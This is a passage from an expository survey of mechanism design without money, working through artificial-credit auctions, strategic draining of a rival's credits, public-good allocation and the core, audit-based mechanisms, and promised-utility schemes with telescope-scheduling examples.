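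The designer could prevent most of this loss with slightly larger endowments. With 17 extra credits, or three standard deviations, a truthful group would almost never run out. But it would usually finish with about 17 credits unspent, and it could gain about 8 percent by inflating its reports to use them. The extra credits therefore also strengthen the incentive to misreport.

Blanchard and Jaillet report the guarantees that Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer prove when agents have a finite set of possible values. The welfare loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(log T/T). A cushion that grows slightly faster than √T would produce this pattern, since it makes running out very rare but leaves more credits unspent. With a hundred times as many rounds, the welfare loss falls to a hundredth, but the possible gain from lying falls only to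 about an eighth. Blanchard and Jaillet point out that the mechanism achieves the fast welfare rate by leaving some incentive to lie, so requiring truth to be exactly optimal generally means accepting a slower rate.

Few agents could calculate their best multiplier in advance, but they can find it by trial and error. In the rule that Berriaud and colleagues study, an agent starts with a guess and divides its endowment evenly over the T rounds to set a spending target for each. After each auction, it raises the multiplier if it spent more than the target and lowers it if it spent less. The rule sets a minimum multiplier, because one near zero would produce enormous bids and use up the endowment within a few rounds. If rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution, the gap between the agent's average result and the best it could have done with hindsight shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

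### How a group can drain its rival

All of this assumed that a group's reports do not affect its rival's later behaviour. This fails in a second-price auction between two groups, because the losing report sets the price. A group can therefore make its rival pay more on nights it does not want itself.

Suppose the first group reports 0.3 whenever its value is below 0.3, and is otherwise truthful. It sometimes wins a night it hardly values, so its spending rises from 0.167 to 0.176 credits per night. But its truthful rival's spending rises to 0.194, and the rival runs out after about 516 nights. The first group still has about 9 credits at that point, and it gets the last 84 nights without spending any. Its total value for the season is about 216 instead of 200.

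This 8 percent gain does not shrink with a longer season. Over 6,000 nights with 1,000 credits each, the rival would run out after about 5,160 nights, and the proportions would be the same. Replacing dollars with credits in a second-price auction therefore does not eliminate the gain from lying when the same two agents meet every time. Berriaud and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming many parallel auctions, with so many agents that any two rarely meet. Using up one rival's credits then brings almost no benefit, and they can show that their bidding rule is an approximate equilibrium.

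An all-pay auction, in which every agent pays for its report whether or not it wins, solves the problem for two agents. *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings*, the 2016 paper by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, combines a repeated all-pay auction with personalised endowments and static pricing rules. It shows that both the gain from untruthful bidding and the loss in efficiency vanish over time.

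For the telescope, the designer can choose a price list that charges for each report the average payment it would have led to in the second-price auction. Against a truthful rival, a group that reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2 on average when it wins, so the price of reporting r is r²/2 credits. A group with value v that treats credits like money gets vr − r²/2 from reporting r, which is highest when r equals v. The average payment is still 1/6, so the endowment is still 100 credits.

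Each group's payment now depends only on its own report, so no group can drain another's credits. A truthful group's total spending also depends less on luck, and its standard deviation falls from 5.8 credits to 3.7. The price of each report stays the same all season, but groups with different expected spending need different endowments. A group that often has urgent nights would expect to make more expensive reports and would need more credits.

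The drawback is that the designer must know the distribution of values to write the price list. A charge of r²/2 is right only if the rival's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second-price auction, the designer needs the distribution only to set the endowments, because the price is the rival's actual report.

### The two general conversions

The 2021 paper *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* extends this approach from auctions to allocation problems in general. It presents two conversions that treat the original mechanism as a black box, so the designer only needs to be able to run it. The more widely applicable conversion requires more computation and more information about values.

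An exact price list is easy to compute for two groups and one telescope, but not for dozens of agents who want different combinations of goods, because the designer would have to average each agent's payment over everything the others might report. The 2017 version of *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* shows that random samples of agents' values can replace a full description of the distribution. This approach needs only about twice as much computation as the original mechanism.

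Sampling can also prevent draining. The designer can allocate the good using the real reports, but calculate each agent's payment by rerunning the mechanism with that agent's real report and randomly drawn reports for everyone else. The payment is then correct on average, and no rival can influence it.

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer also consider agents who are not truthful. For two agents, they prove that one of their credit mechanisms has a vanishing price of anarchy, meaning that welfare in every equilibrium approaches the best achievable level as the number of rounds grows.

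The all-pay auction for the telescope shows how such a result is possible. If the rival reports d on some night, a truthful group wins whenever its value is above d, which gives it (1 − d²)/2 on average. This is 1/2 minus the rival's payment of d²/2, so each credit the rival spends reduces the truthful group's value by exactly one unit. Over 600 nights, the truthful group gets 300 minus what the rival spends. The rival has only 100 credits, so the group can count on about 200 however the rival behaves, minus a few units because its own credits run out early in some seasons. As with quotas, neither group will accept less than this in equilibrium, so together they get nearly all of the first best of 400.

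This argument fails with three groups, because two of them can coordinate against the third. If two rivals take turns, one reporting 0.79 while the other reports 0, they spend as many credits as two truthful rivals would, but they cut a truthful third group's utility by about a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.185 per night. The simple guarantee therefore no longer rules out a bad equilibrium, though this example does not prove that three groups would reach one.

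The 2017 version also uses the two-agent result to show that there is an exactly Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism with vanishing welfare loss. By the revelation principle, the designer can ask both agents for their true values and play the credit mechanism's equilibrium strategies for them. The designer would have to calculate the equilibrium to build this mechanism, while the credit mechanism requires only prices and endowments.

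### Goods that several agents can share

A telescope can point at only one target at a time, but any number of groups can use the data. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the conversion from money to credits for such shared goods. The designer can produce the good in only a fraction α of the rounds. In each of these rounds, the designer also decides which agents get access, for example by delaying the release of data to the others. The agents' values are independent from round to round, but within a round they may be related in any way.

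Sharing creates a problem that an ordinary auction does not have. When a new supernova appears, every group wants the data and knows that the others do too. Each may therefore report a low value and hope that the others pay for the observation. This behavior, called free-riding, can leave a good unproduced even if the agents together value it at far more than its cost.

Each agent i has a share α_i, and the shares add up to α. The designer gives each agent α_i T credits, sets the cost of an observation at 1 credit, and runs a mechanism designed for money in each of the T rounds. The mechanism must collect at least 1 credit in total for each observation, and it may never charge an agent more than the value the agent reported. The first condition keeps the designer within its limit of αT observations, because the agents start with only αT credits in total.

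Endowments here depend on the agents' shares and not on their expected spending, so the designer doesn't need to know how values are distributed. Onyeze and colleagues contrast this with the earlier conversion and with Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas, which both need detailed knowledge of the distribution. The drawback is that agents will generally not report their true values. They give the example of a single agent whose values lie between 0 and 1/2. An observation costs 1 credit and the mechanism may not charge more than the agent reports, so a truthful agent would never get anything. If the agent has enough credits for a quarter of the rounds, it should instead divide its values by 0.375, so that it reports at least 1 in exactly the quarter of rounds it values most.

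Onyeze and colleagues describe a value-scaling strategy, in which the agent divides all its values by the same multiplier, which it chooses so that its credits last until the end. They consider such strategies natural for AI agents or automated bidders, which a user could set up with one multiplier and leave to report the scaled value in each round.

### Comparing outcomes with the core

Onyeze and colleagues use the core, a benchmark from cooperative game theory, instead of the sum of the agents' utilities. An outcome is in the core if no coalition of agents could use its combined share to choose its own rounds and make every member better off. With equal shares, for example, a coalition of half the agents could choose half as many observations as the designer makes in total. An outcome is in the γ-approximate core if no coalition could give every member more than 1 + γ times its current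 utility, apart from an amount that vanishes as T grows.

The mechanism the designer converts determines how close the agents get to the core. The simplest candidate gives everyone access if the reports add up to at least 1, and divides the cost in proportion to the reports. It wastes nothing, but it encourages free-riding. If two groups each report 0.8, they pay half a credit each. If one reports 0.3 instead, the total is still above 1, and that group gets the same data for 0.27 credits. When agents may choose only a multiplier, they can't lower their reports only on nights when others want the data badly. Onyeze and colleagues show that, under this restriction, there is an approximate equilibrium whose outcome is in the core, apart from the vanishing amount.

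If agents can report whatever they like, the designer needs a mechanism that would be truthful with money. Moulin and Shenker's (2001) mechanism finds the largest group of agents who are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost, and excludes everyone else. If the cost is one credit and three groups report 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the first two pay half a credit each. The third gets no data, although giving it access would cost nothing. Lying about one's value doesn't help, because an agent's report affects only whether it is included at the price on offer. But excluding agents wastes value. In the worst case, n agents report just under 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. No k of them are all willing to pay 1/k, so the mechanism produces nothing, even though the reports add up to almost the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The lost surplus, after subtracting the cost, is almost H_n −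 1.

The main theorem of Onyeze and colleagues turns this single-round loss into a guarantee for the whole season. If the mechanism never loses more than γ in a round, the agents have an approximate equilibrium in value-scaling strategies, and its outcome is in the γ-approximate core with high probability. For Moulin and Shenker's mechanism, γ is H_n − 1. No coalition can then give all its members more than H_n times what they have, where H_n is 1.83 with three agents, 2.93 with ten and 5.19 with a hundred.

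The multipliers make the proof possible, because they convert every agent's values into credits. Take a coalition whose combined share is a, so that it could choose a fraction a of the rounds. Measured in credits per round, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. In the rounds the coalition would choose, its members' surplus (value minus cost) could exceed the surplus they already get by at most γ per round, or γa in total. Reports from agents outside the coalition can only help the members.
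2. The members currently spend all their credits, which comes to a. The rounds they would choose also cost a. The two costs cancel, so the members' total value could rise by at most γa.
3. The mechanism never charges agents more than they report, so the members' current value is at least a. Their total value could therefore rise to at most 1 + γ times what it is now.
4. If the total cannot grow by more than this factor, at least one member's utility cannot either, and that member has no reason to join.

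When the original mechanism is truthful with money, agents cannot gain more than a vanishing amount by abandoning value scaling, even with a strategy that reacts to the full history. The proof is the earlier argument about leftover credits, with each agent's own multiplier in place of 1. Draining is not a threat here because when an agent runs out of credits, fewer agents remain to split the cost, so its partners lose, whereas a rival in an auction would gain.

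### Whether the factor can be improved

Onyeze and colleagues show that the factor is the best possible for this mechanism. In their example with three groups, each group has a share of 1/6, so the telescope can operate on half of all nights. On half of the nights, the groups value the data at just under 1, 1/2 and 1/3, in random order. Each of the other nights matters to only one group, which values it at 1.

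Suppose all three groups use a multiplier of 1. On a shared night, no set of groups is willing to split the cost equally, so the telescope stays closed. On a night that matters to one group, that group pays the full credit. Every group spends exactly its share and gets a utility of 1/6 per night. If the telescope had operated on the shared nights instead, each group would have received about 0.31, or 1.83 times as much. No group can bring this about by changing its own reports, so the groups are in an approximate equilibrium.

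A different truthful mechanism would not help if it treats equal reports equally, gives access to anyone willing to pay the whole cost alone, and never collects more than the cost. Onyeze and colleagues combine their result with earlier work by Dobzinski and colleagues (2018) to show that no such mechanism can guarantee a γ below H_n − 1. If the mechanism may collect more than the cost, their lower bound falls to H_n/16 − 1. This bound is negative for fewer than about five million agents, so for any realistic number of research groups it does not rule out that a mechanism that collects a surplus could do much better.

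The guarantee also covers only equilibria in which agents make their credits last. If the other groups spend heavily at the start of the season, a group's best response may be to do the same, since it would have nobody to share costs with later. Onyeze and colleagues regard the equilibrium with lasting credits as the natural one for agents, because a set of agents does better when all of them pace their spending. They do not show that agents who start with other strategies would reach it.

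## What a budget fixed in advance reveals, and what happens when it is wrong

When a research group divides all its values by one multiplier, its reports show how much more it values one night than another, but not whether all its nights are unusually valuable. Suppose the two groups again bid in the second-price auction, each with 100 credits to spend over 600 nights, and their values are usually spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every night this year is worth twice as much as usual to the first group, one more credit would win it twice as much value. Its multiplier therefore doubles along with its values, and its reports stay the same.

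The telescope therefore goes to the same group each night as in an ordinary year. The first group gets an average value of 2/3 per night instead of 1/3, the second still gets 1/3, and the total is 1. A designer who knew about the exceptional year would give the first group every night when its doubled value exceeded the second group's value, for a total of 1.083. The credit system loses 8 percent of this first-best total, and a longer season would not reduce the loss.

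### Relative and absolute need

Tokarski distinguishes an agent's absolute values, such as 8 for a load of cereal and 2 for a load of fresh produce, from its relative values, which are the shares 0.8 and 0.2. If utilities add up across goods, the best choice for this agent from any menu is also best for an agent with values 80 and 20, so no mechanism without payments can reveal which agent needs the food more.

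The designer can still use a statistical link between the two kinds of value. Suppose there is one load of food per food bank, and half the loads are cereal and half are produce. Half the food banks value a load of either food at 10. The other half are specialists, who value a load of one food at 4 and the other at nothing, and each food has equally many specialists. If every food bank chooses one kind of food and gets a full load of it, the average utility is 7.

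Suppose each food bank can now choose between two thirds of a load of one kind of food and two thirds of a load of each kind. The specialists gain nothing from the second food, so they are willing to take the smaller option, and a slightly larger portion would make them prefer it. The flexible food banks take both kinds and get a third more food than before. The supply is just sufficient, and average utility rises to 8 because the food banks willing to accept a mixture happen to be the ones with greater need.

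If the specialists were the needier half, with a value of 10 against 4 for the flexible food banks, the same menu would lower average utility from 7 to 6. Nor can the designer offer an opposite menu that favours the specialists, since flexible agents will accept anything a specialist would accept. Tokarski cites evidence from Cook and colleagues (2023) that poorer households are less selective when they apply for affordable housing, but suggests that the reverse may be true for specialised school programmes. Because a designer cannot infer the link between need and selectivity from choices alone, they need evidence from outside the mechanism.

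### What credits and destroyed payments each capture

Queues and paperwork can reveal absolute need, because an agent with higher values will put up with more waiting or form-filling. Cai and colleagues ask how much a designer can achieve with either credits or destroyed payments such as these. Their market is one-shot and has many items, and each agent learns all its values before it spends anything. This model would fit a committee that allocates the whole season's nights in January, but not one that allocates each night as it comes.

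In the proportional credit mechanism of Cai and colleagues, each agent receives an endowment of credits, spreads it over the items, and wins each item with a probability equal to its share of the credits on that item. An agent that places 30 of the 120 credits on an item wins it a quarter of the time. The designer also places a few credits on every item for each agent, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Under the alternative, separate selling, the designer runs one auction per item and destroys the payments. Cai and colleagues compare both mechanisms with the highest surplus (value minus destroyed payments) that any Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism could achieve, which may be below the first best.

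Credits fail when there is only one item. Suppose 100 agents each value it at 100 with probability 1/100 and at 1 otherwise. No scheme without payments can yield more than the average value, 1.99. If the designer can collect payments that are then destroyed, they can go through the agents in a fixed order and give the item to the first who reports 100, charging that agent 1. An agent with value 1 gains nothing by lying, and the expected surplus is about 63.

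Selling items separately does badly when there are many items and high values are rare for each of them. Suppose there are 1,024 agents and 1,024 items, and an agent values an item at k or more with probability 1/2^k, up to a maximum of 10. Separate auctions of any design yield at most 2 per item on average. Suppose instead that each agent names its favourite item, and the designer picks a winner at random from those who named it. Most agents have at least one item worth 10 to them, and each agent wins with probability 0.63, so this yields at least 4 per item without destroying anything. With about a million agents and items and a maximum of 20, it yields at least 8 per item, while separate auctions still yield at most 2. The advantage grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of items.

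Cai and colleagues show that the two devices never fail together by imagining that an agent draws its values twice, independently. The stable part of its surplus is the average of the lower of the two resulting utilities, and the variation is half the average gap between them. These add up to the agent's expected utility. An agent that always gets 1 has a stable part of 1 and no variation. An agent that gets 100 with probability 1/100, and otherwise nothing, has the same expected utility but a stable part of 0.01.

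Credits capture the stable part because an agent has the same purchasing power whatever its values are. Let B be its endowment, and let c be the average number of credits that its rivals and the designer place on some bundle of items. If the agent spreads its credits over the bundle in proportion to the credits already there, it wins each item with probability at least B/(B + c). Each agent could bid this way on the bundle that the benchmark would give it. These bundles don't overlap, so the rival credits on them total at most the agents' combined endowment, plus the designer's few credits. On a suitable average, c is therefore no larger than B, and the agents together secure at least half of the stable part in every Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

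The endowments must follow the same logic. Cai and colleagues set each agent's endowment by taking the square root of the value it would receive under the benchmark, averaging over its possible types, and squaring the result. If an agent would receive 16 or 4 with equal chance, its endowment is 9, close to the mean of 10. If it would receive 100 with probability 1/100 and nothing otherwise, its endowment is 0.01, although the mean is 1. A larger endowment would mostly raise the price for everyone else, because the agent would rarely have good use for the extra credits.

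Destroyed payments can instead identify the draws in which an item is unusually valuable. When an agent's values for different items add up, the total variation is at most the surplus from separate selling. The benchmark is therefore at most twice the surplus from credits plus the surplus from separate selling, so the better of the two achieves at least a third of the benchmark. The designer can get as close as it likes to this factor of 3 by making its own credits small.

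The factor rises to 3.80 when an extra item may be worth less to an agent that already has others. Winning one auction can then lower the value of winning another, so bidding honestly in every auction may no longer be optimal. The designer can make honest bidding optimal again by letting each agent keep only its best offer, but this loses some surplus. In the worst case, the better device may secure only 26 percent of the benchmark. The designer also needs to know the distribution of values to tell which device is better, although if agents have identical prospects, it can simply give them equal endowments.

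### When agents can only rank their options

Many organisations collect only a ranking of the options, which contains even less information than credit spending. *Dynamic assignment without money* (Combe, Nora and Tercieux, 2025) studies this case for a very large population in which each person needs one item at each of several dates, such as students who take a course every semester. Unlike the quotas and repeated auctions of the earlier sections, its model allows the value of one course to depend on the others a student takes, but it assumes that students know their preferences over whole sequences of courses from the start.

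The "spot mechanism" uses virtual money. The designer sets a price for every item at each date and gives each agent a random budget. At each date, the agent takes any item it can afford and carries the rest forward. The budget does not depend on anything the agent reports, so a large budget is due to luck and doesn't show that the agent has a greater need.

Combe and colleagues prove that spot mechanisms are exactly the rules that are both incentive compatible and ordinally efficient. A rule is incentive compatible if an honest ranking gives an agent the best chance of getting one of its top k sequences, for every k. It is ordinally efficient if no rearrangement of the same supply of items would improve these chances for some agents without worsening them for any agent. The theorem requires full support, meaning that every possible strict ranking of the sequences occurs in a positive fraction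 of the population.

In one example, a school offers two courses, mathematics and finance, over two semesters. Mathematics is free, while finance costs 1/3 in the first semester and 2/3 in the second. Anna most wants mathematics followed by finance, and Ben most wants the reverse. Each ranks the other's favourite second. If the school draws two separate budgets between 0 and 1 for each student, one per semester, Anna gets Ben's favourite sequence with probability 4/9, and Ben gets Anna's with probability 1/9. Both would gain by trading equal amounts of these chances, so the rule is inefficient.

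With a single budget for both semesters, Ben can buy his favourite sequence whenever he has at least 1/3. With less, he can afford only mathematics twice. He never ends up with Anna's favourite, so the two have nothing to trade. Combe and colleagues note that Wharton's business school uses separate budgets for each semester. Budish and colleagues (2017) defend such budgets, arguing that students find it hard to decide how much to save.

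A single budget is not enough if the school prices whole sequences arbitrarily. Suppose mathematics then finance is free, the reverse order costs 1/3, finance twice costs 2/3 and mathematics twice costs 1. A student who prefers more expensive sequences to cheaper ones gets each of the three cheapest with probability 1/3. The school could use the same places to give this student mathematics twice with probability 1/3 and finance twice with probability 2/3, which the student would prefer. Pricing each sequence as the sum of its course prices prevents this, because mathematics twice and finance twice then cost as much together as the two mixed sequences.

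Full support guarantees that a student with such a ranking exists. Without it, a rule that is not a spot mechanism can be efficient. Suppose the two specialised sequences are free and every mixed sequence is priced above every student's budget. Some students want mathematics twice and get it, and others want finance twice and get it. A third group would prefer a mixed sequence but settles for mathematics twice. They could improve only by taking finance places from students who already have their favourite, so the rule is efficient. If some students who wanted a mixed sequence had instead settled for finance twice, they could trade with the third group, and the rule would no longer be efficient.

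The full-support condition is demanding if taken literally. Two courses over two semesters allow 24 rankings, but ten courses allow more rankings than any population could contain. However, Combe and colleagues show that, even without full support, spot mechanisms are the only rules that stay close to an efficient and incentive-compatible rule when the distribution of preferences changes slightly. Spot mechanisms also leave the designer much less to specify. In the two-course example, a general rule requires 96 probabilities, while a spot mechanism requires only four prices and a budget distribution with at most four levels.

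If agents can also express how strongly they prefer one sequence to another, the designer can let each agent choose a budget lottery from a menu, such as a guaranteed medium budget or a gamble between a large budget and nothing. A student who cares about only one expensive course would take the gamble. Combe and colleagues prove that, under a similar condition, the rules that use such menus are exactly the incentive-compatible and Pareto-efficient ones. But doubling all of a student's utilities would not change which lottery the student chooses, so the designer still cannot infer absolute need from that choice.

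### Halving one group's endowment

Suppose the two telescope groups have the same distribution of values in an ordinary year, but the designer underestimates the second group's values and gives it 50 credits instead of 100. Both groups pace their spending, and neither tries to make the other run out of credits.

Let v be the first group's value on some night and w the second group's. The first group reports av and the second reports arw, where r is below 1 because the second group has fewer credits. The second group wins when v is below rw, which happens with probability rw. The averages per night are:

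- The second group's utility is the average of w × rw, which is r/3.
- The second group pays av when it wins, for an average of ar²/6.
- The first group's utility is the average of v over the nights when v exceeds rw, which is 1/2 − r²/6.
- The first group pays arw when it wins, for an average of ar(3 − 2r)/6.

The second group can spend only half as much as the first, so

r/(3 − 2r) = 1/2, which gives r = 3/4.

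At equal values, the poorer group's report is three quarters of the richer group's. The richer group must also spend 1/6 of a credit per night, which gives a = 8/9. It therefore reports 89 percent of its value, and the poorer group reports 67 percent.

The second group's utility falls from 1/3 to 1/4 per night, while the first group's rises from 1/3 to 13/32, or 0.406. Total welfare falls only from 0.667 to 0.656. Over the season, the second group loses 50 units of value, and the first group gains almost 44 of them. The same formulas give the result of other mistakes when the first group keeps its 100 credits:

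| Second group's credits | Ratio of reports r | Second group's utility | First group's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 90 | 0.96 | 0.321 | 0.345 | 0.666 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.406 | 0.656 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.490 | 0.573 |

Total welfare changes so little because the telescope goes to the wrong group only when v lies between rw and w. With r = 3/4, this happens one night in eight, and the two values then differ by an average of only 1/12. In general, the total falls by (1 − r)²/6, while the poorer group loses (1 − r)/3. A small mistake therefore barely changes the total, but the poorer group's loss is proportional to the size of the mistake. With r = 3/4, a designer who looked only at total welfare would see a drop of 1.6 percent and might miss that one group had lost a quarter of its utility.

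If the designer halved both endowments, both groups would halve their reports and the allocation would not change, so only the ratio of the endowments matters. In the first group's exceptional year, the first best requires r = 1/2, because a night at the same point in each group's usual range is worth half as much to the second group. The formula r/(3 − 2r) then gives a ratio of 1/4, so a group that needs every night twice as much should have four times as many credits.

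Tokarski studies how to allocate several kinds of goods when the designer can observe which group each agent belongs to, and shows that giving each group its own endowment at common prices is almost never exactly optimal. The reason is that a larger endowment lets a group buy more of everything in the same proportion. For example, if food banks in farming regions already get fresh produce from local growers, the designer may do better to reserve some shelf-stable food for them than to raise their endowments.

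### Audits in place of a known distribution

A designer could try to estimate the right endowments from past reports, but agents who expected this would have a reason to exaggerate. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, drop credits and let the designer check some of the reports. They keep total welfare as the goal, while other researchers respond to an unknown distribution by guaranteeing each agent a fraction of its ideal utility.

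In each of T rounds, K agents report values between 0 and 1, and the agent with the highest report gets the good. The designer may then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value. The designer cannot take the good back, so the only punishment is to exclude a liar from all later rounds. Unlike credits, an audit shows absolute need, so an agent whose need is unusually high one year can benefit from reporting it. But the designer must be able to measure different agents' values on the same scale.

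The simplest scheme audits every winner with the same probability p. An agent that lies gains at most 1 and risks losing all its future utility with probability p, so it will be honest if it expects more than 1/p from the remaining rounds. With p = 0.1, a telescope group that expects 1/3 per night will not lie until about 30 nights remain. Dai and colleagues prove that with K agents, the total welfare loss over all rounds is at most K(K − 1)/p. For two groups and 600 nights, this means 60 audits on average and a loss of at most 20, or 5 percent of the first best.

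The designer can audit more efficiently by auditing rarely at first and more often as the end approaches, when agents have less to lose. If the designer knew that each group expected 1/3 per night, it could audit with a probability of 3 divided by the number of nights left. The probability is 1 percent with 300 nights left, 10 percent with 30 left, and 100 percent for the last few. The designer would audit about 19 times in 600 nights and only about 33 times in 60,000, because the sum of 1/n grows with the logarithm of the number of terms.

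The designer does not know what each group expects, so the actual mechanism, AdaAudit, estimates it from how often each agent wins. Because agents may also try to distort this record, the mechanism lets any agent flag an estimate as wrong, which restarts the estimation. If the estimate for one agent is too high, the designer will audit that agent too rarely, and its rivals have reason to object. If it is too low, the designer will audit the agent too often, and the agent itself will object.

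Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total welfare loss is at most K², however many rounds there are. For two groups, the loss is at most 4 over the whole season. The expected number of audits grows in proportion to K³ log T/c, where c is a positive number that at least one agent's value never falls below.

The constants matter for a real telescope. Suppose the two groups win equally often and c is 0.5. The mechanism's formula then sets the audit probability at 80 divided by the number of nights left. Over 600 nights, that means about 240 audits, plus those needed for the estimates, and guarantees a loss of at most 4. Auditing 40 percent of winners at random would take the same 240 audits and guarantee a loss of at most 5, so the adaptive scheme offers little advantage. Over 60,000 nights, the adaptive scheme needs about 610 audits to keep the limit at 4,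 while random audits at that rate would guarantee only that the loss is at most about 200.

The loss can stay this small only if the designer carries out some audits. Dai and colleagues construct a case with two agents in which a designer who carries out fewer than some constant number of audits has a loss that grows at least as fast as √(T/log T). This bound holds even if the designer knows the distribution, because exclusion from future rounds is a limited punishment.

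Audits do not have to be perfect. If every winner can inflate its audited value by up to the same fixed amount, all agents add that amount to their reports, so the order of the reports stays the same and the guarantees still hold. Random errors do more harm because they can permanently exclude an honest agent. If an audit is wrong with probability ε, the bound on the total loss over T rounds gains a term proportional to εT log T, and Dai and colleagues can show only an approximate equilibrium. The error rate must therefore fall as T grows, to about 1/√T or less, for AdaAudit to match the approximate incentive guarantees of credit schemes that rely on a known distribution.

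## Promised future utility as a currency that makes truth exactly optimal

A designer can use audits without knowing how values are distributed. A designer who does know the distribution can remove the incentive to lie that remains under credits. That incentive exists because an agent may end up with too many credits or too few, so one more credit is not always worth one unit of utility. The promised-utility method replaces each agent's credit balance with a record of the future utility the designer owes that agent. The designer must then deliver exactly that amount in later rounds.

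The two-night scheme for the telescope already contained a debt of this kind, because the designer owed the loser of the first night a second night worth 2.5 on average. When there is no last night, the designer revises the debts after every round. Balseiro and colleagues take this method from research on long-term contracts by Spear and Srivastava (1987) and Thomas and Worrall (1990), among others. Its main advantage is that the designer needs to remember only one number per agent, the future utility it is owed. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but an agent that cares only about its expected utility is indifferent between histories that leave it with the same prospects.

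### One night's accounts

Let B_i be the promise to agent i, meaning the total discounted utility it can expect from tonight onwards, which is its average per round divided by 1 − δ. Once the agents have reported, the designer gives each agent a chance x_i of winning tonight and a new promise B_i′ for tomorrow. The rule must meet three conditions:

- Feasibility: the chances x_i add up to at most 1.
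- Promise-keeping: B_i = E[v_i x_i + δB_i′], so that tonight's expected value and tomorrow's discounted promise together equal the old promise.
- Incentive compatibility: v P_i(v) + δW_i(v) ≥ v P_i(r) + δW_i(r) for every true value v and every other report r. Here P_i(r) is the agent's chance of winning if it reports r while the others are truthful, and W_i(r) is its average new promise.

The last condition rules out a lie on any single night. It also rules out longer plans, because an agent could improve any finite series of lies by dropping the last one, and discounting makes lies in the distant future almost irrelevant.

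Blanchard and Jaillet show that once the designer has chosen who wins for each set of reports, promise-keeping and incentive compatibility fix W_i(r) for every report. The designer can still choose how an agent's new promise varies with the other agents' reports, as long as the average stays the same.

### Promises the designer can deliver

A designer who cannot pay money can keep its promises only by giving out future nights, and a promise-keeping equation alone does not guarantee that there will be enough of them. Suppose δ is 0.9985 and the designer owes a research group 200 units of utility. It could give the group nothing tonight and owe it 200/0.9985, or 200.3, tomorrow. The equation holds, and it would hold again if the designer did the same the next night. But if the group's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, receiving every future night would be worth only 0.5/0.0015, or 333,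 to it. After 341 nights of postponement, the debt would exceed that amount.

The designer therefore has to restrict itself to promises that it can keep by making only other promises that it can keep. Take any bounded set S of promises, where each element lists one promise for every agent. Let 𝓑(S) contain all the promises that the designer can honour with a rule that meets the three conditions and always leads to new promises inside S. If S lies within 𝓑(S), the designer can start anywhere in S and continue forever, and Balseiro and colleagues call such a set self-generating. The set of achievable utilities is the largest bounded set for which

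S = 𝓑(S).

It is a fixed point of 𝓑, which means that applying 𝓑 leaves it unchanged.

Fixed odds are a simple example of a self-generating set. If the designer owes two groups 167 each, it can toss a coin tonight and owe them 167 each again tomorrow. A designer who could see all values could give each group an average value of 1/3 per night, for a promise of 222 each. The achievable set lies between what fixed odds can deliver and what a fully informed designer could deliver.

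A computer can approximate the achievable set by applying 𝓑 repeatedly. Balseiro and colleagues instead shrink the fully informed designer's set by a factor F and prove that, for two sufficiently patient agents, the smaller set is self-generating under an explicit rule. They assume that the agents' values are continuous and that no value in the range is too rare or too common. Gurkan (2019), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Money*, gives an example with δ = 0.9985 and F = 0.9. With these numbers, the designer starts by promising each telescope group 200 instead of 222.

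### The weighted rule and a worked update

Each night, the designer first turns the promises into weights. It adds the same amount to both promises until the pair reaches the outer edge of the smaller set. That point corresponds to particular weights, as every efficient division of utility does, and the agent with the highest weighted value wins. An agent with a larger promise gets a larger weight. The two telescope groups start with equal promises and therefore equal weights, so the higher report wins on the first night.

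Next, the designer works out what each report costs the other group. A group that reports r takes the telescope whenever its rival's value is below r. The rival's average loss, counting nights on which it keeps the telescope as zero, is r²/2. This is the price of reporting r in the all-pay auction for the same groups. The designer subtracts this amount from the reporting group's promise and adds it to the rival's. If the groups report r₁ and r₂, the first group's new promise is

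B₁′ = (B₁ − 1/3 − r₁²/2 + r₂²/2)/δ.

The 1/3 is the value a group expects to receive tonight, which counts toward the debt. Dividing by δ adds interest because the group has to wait until tomorrow for the rest.

Suppose both promises are 200 and the groups report 0.8 and 0.6. The first group wins. Its report costs 0.32 and its rival's costs 0.18, so the new promises are

B₁′ = (200 − 0.333 − 0.32 + 0.18)/0.9985 = 199.83,

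B₂′ = (200 − 0.333 − 0.18 + 0.32)/0.9985 = 200.11.

The winner's promise has fallen and the loser's has risen. Tomorrow the second group will have a very slightly larger weight.

As in the all-pay auction, these charges make the true value the best report. For example, if the first group's value is 0.8, the group would gain 0.16 tonight by reporting 1 but lose an extra 0.18 in promised utility.

Unlike a credit, a unit of promised utility is always worth exactly one unit of future utility because of promise-keeping, so no group ever has spare units or needs to ration them. A group also cannot gain by reducing what the designer owes its rival. As long as the rival is truthful, the group's expected future utility is equal to its own promise, however little the rival is owed.

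### Why the rival's promise has to move too

Each group's charge is passed to the other group, so the two new promises add up to 399.93 whatever the groups report. This is within the 400 that the smaller set allows. Making each group's new promise depend only on its own report would preserve the same incentives, but the total could exceed that limit. If both groups reported 0, both promises would rise to 200.13, for a total of 400.27.

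Balseiro and colleagues note that the promised-utility mechanism resembles the expected-externality mechanism, which Arrow (1979) and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) developed for settings with money. In that mechanism, each agent pays the other agents the average cost that its report imposes on them, so no money enters or leaves the group. The promised-utility version has a similar purpose, since the designer has no outside source of utility to cover a shortfall. Balseiro and colleagues prove that, among all the ways to keep the required averages, this one keeps the worst-case promises as far inside the edge as possible.

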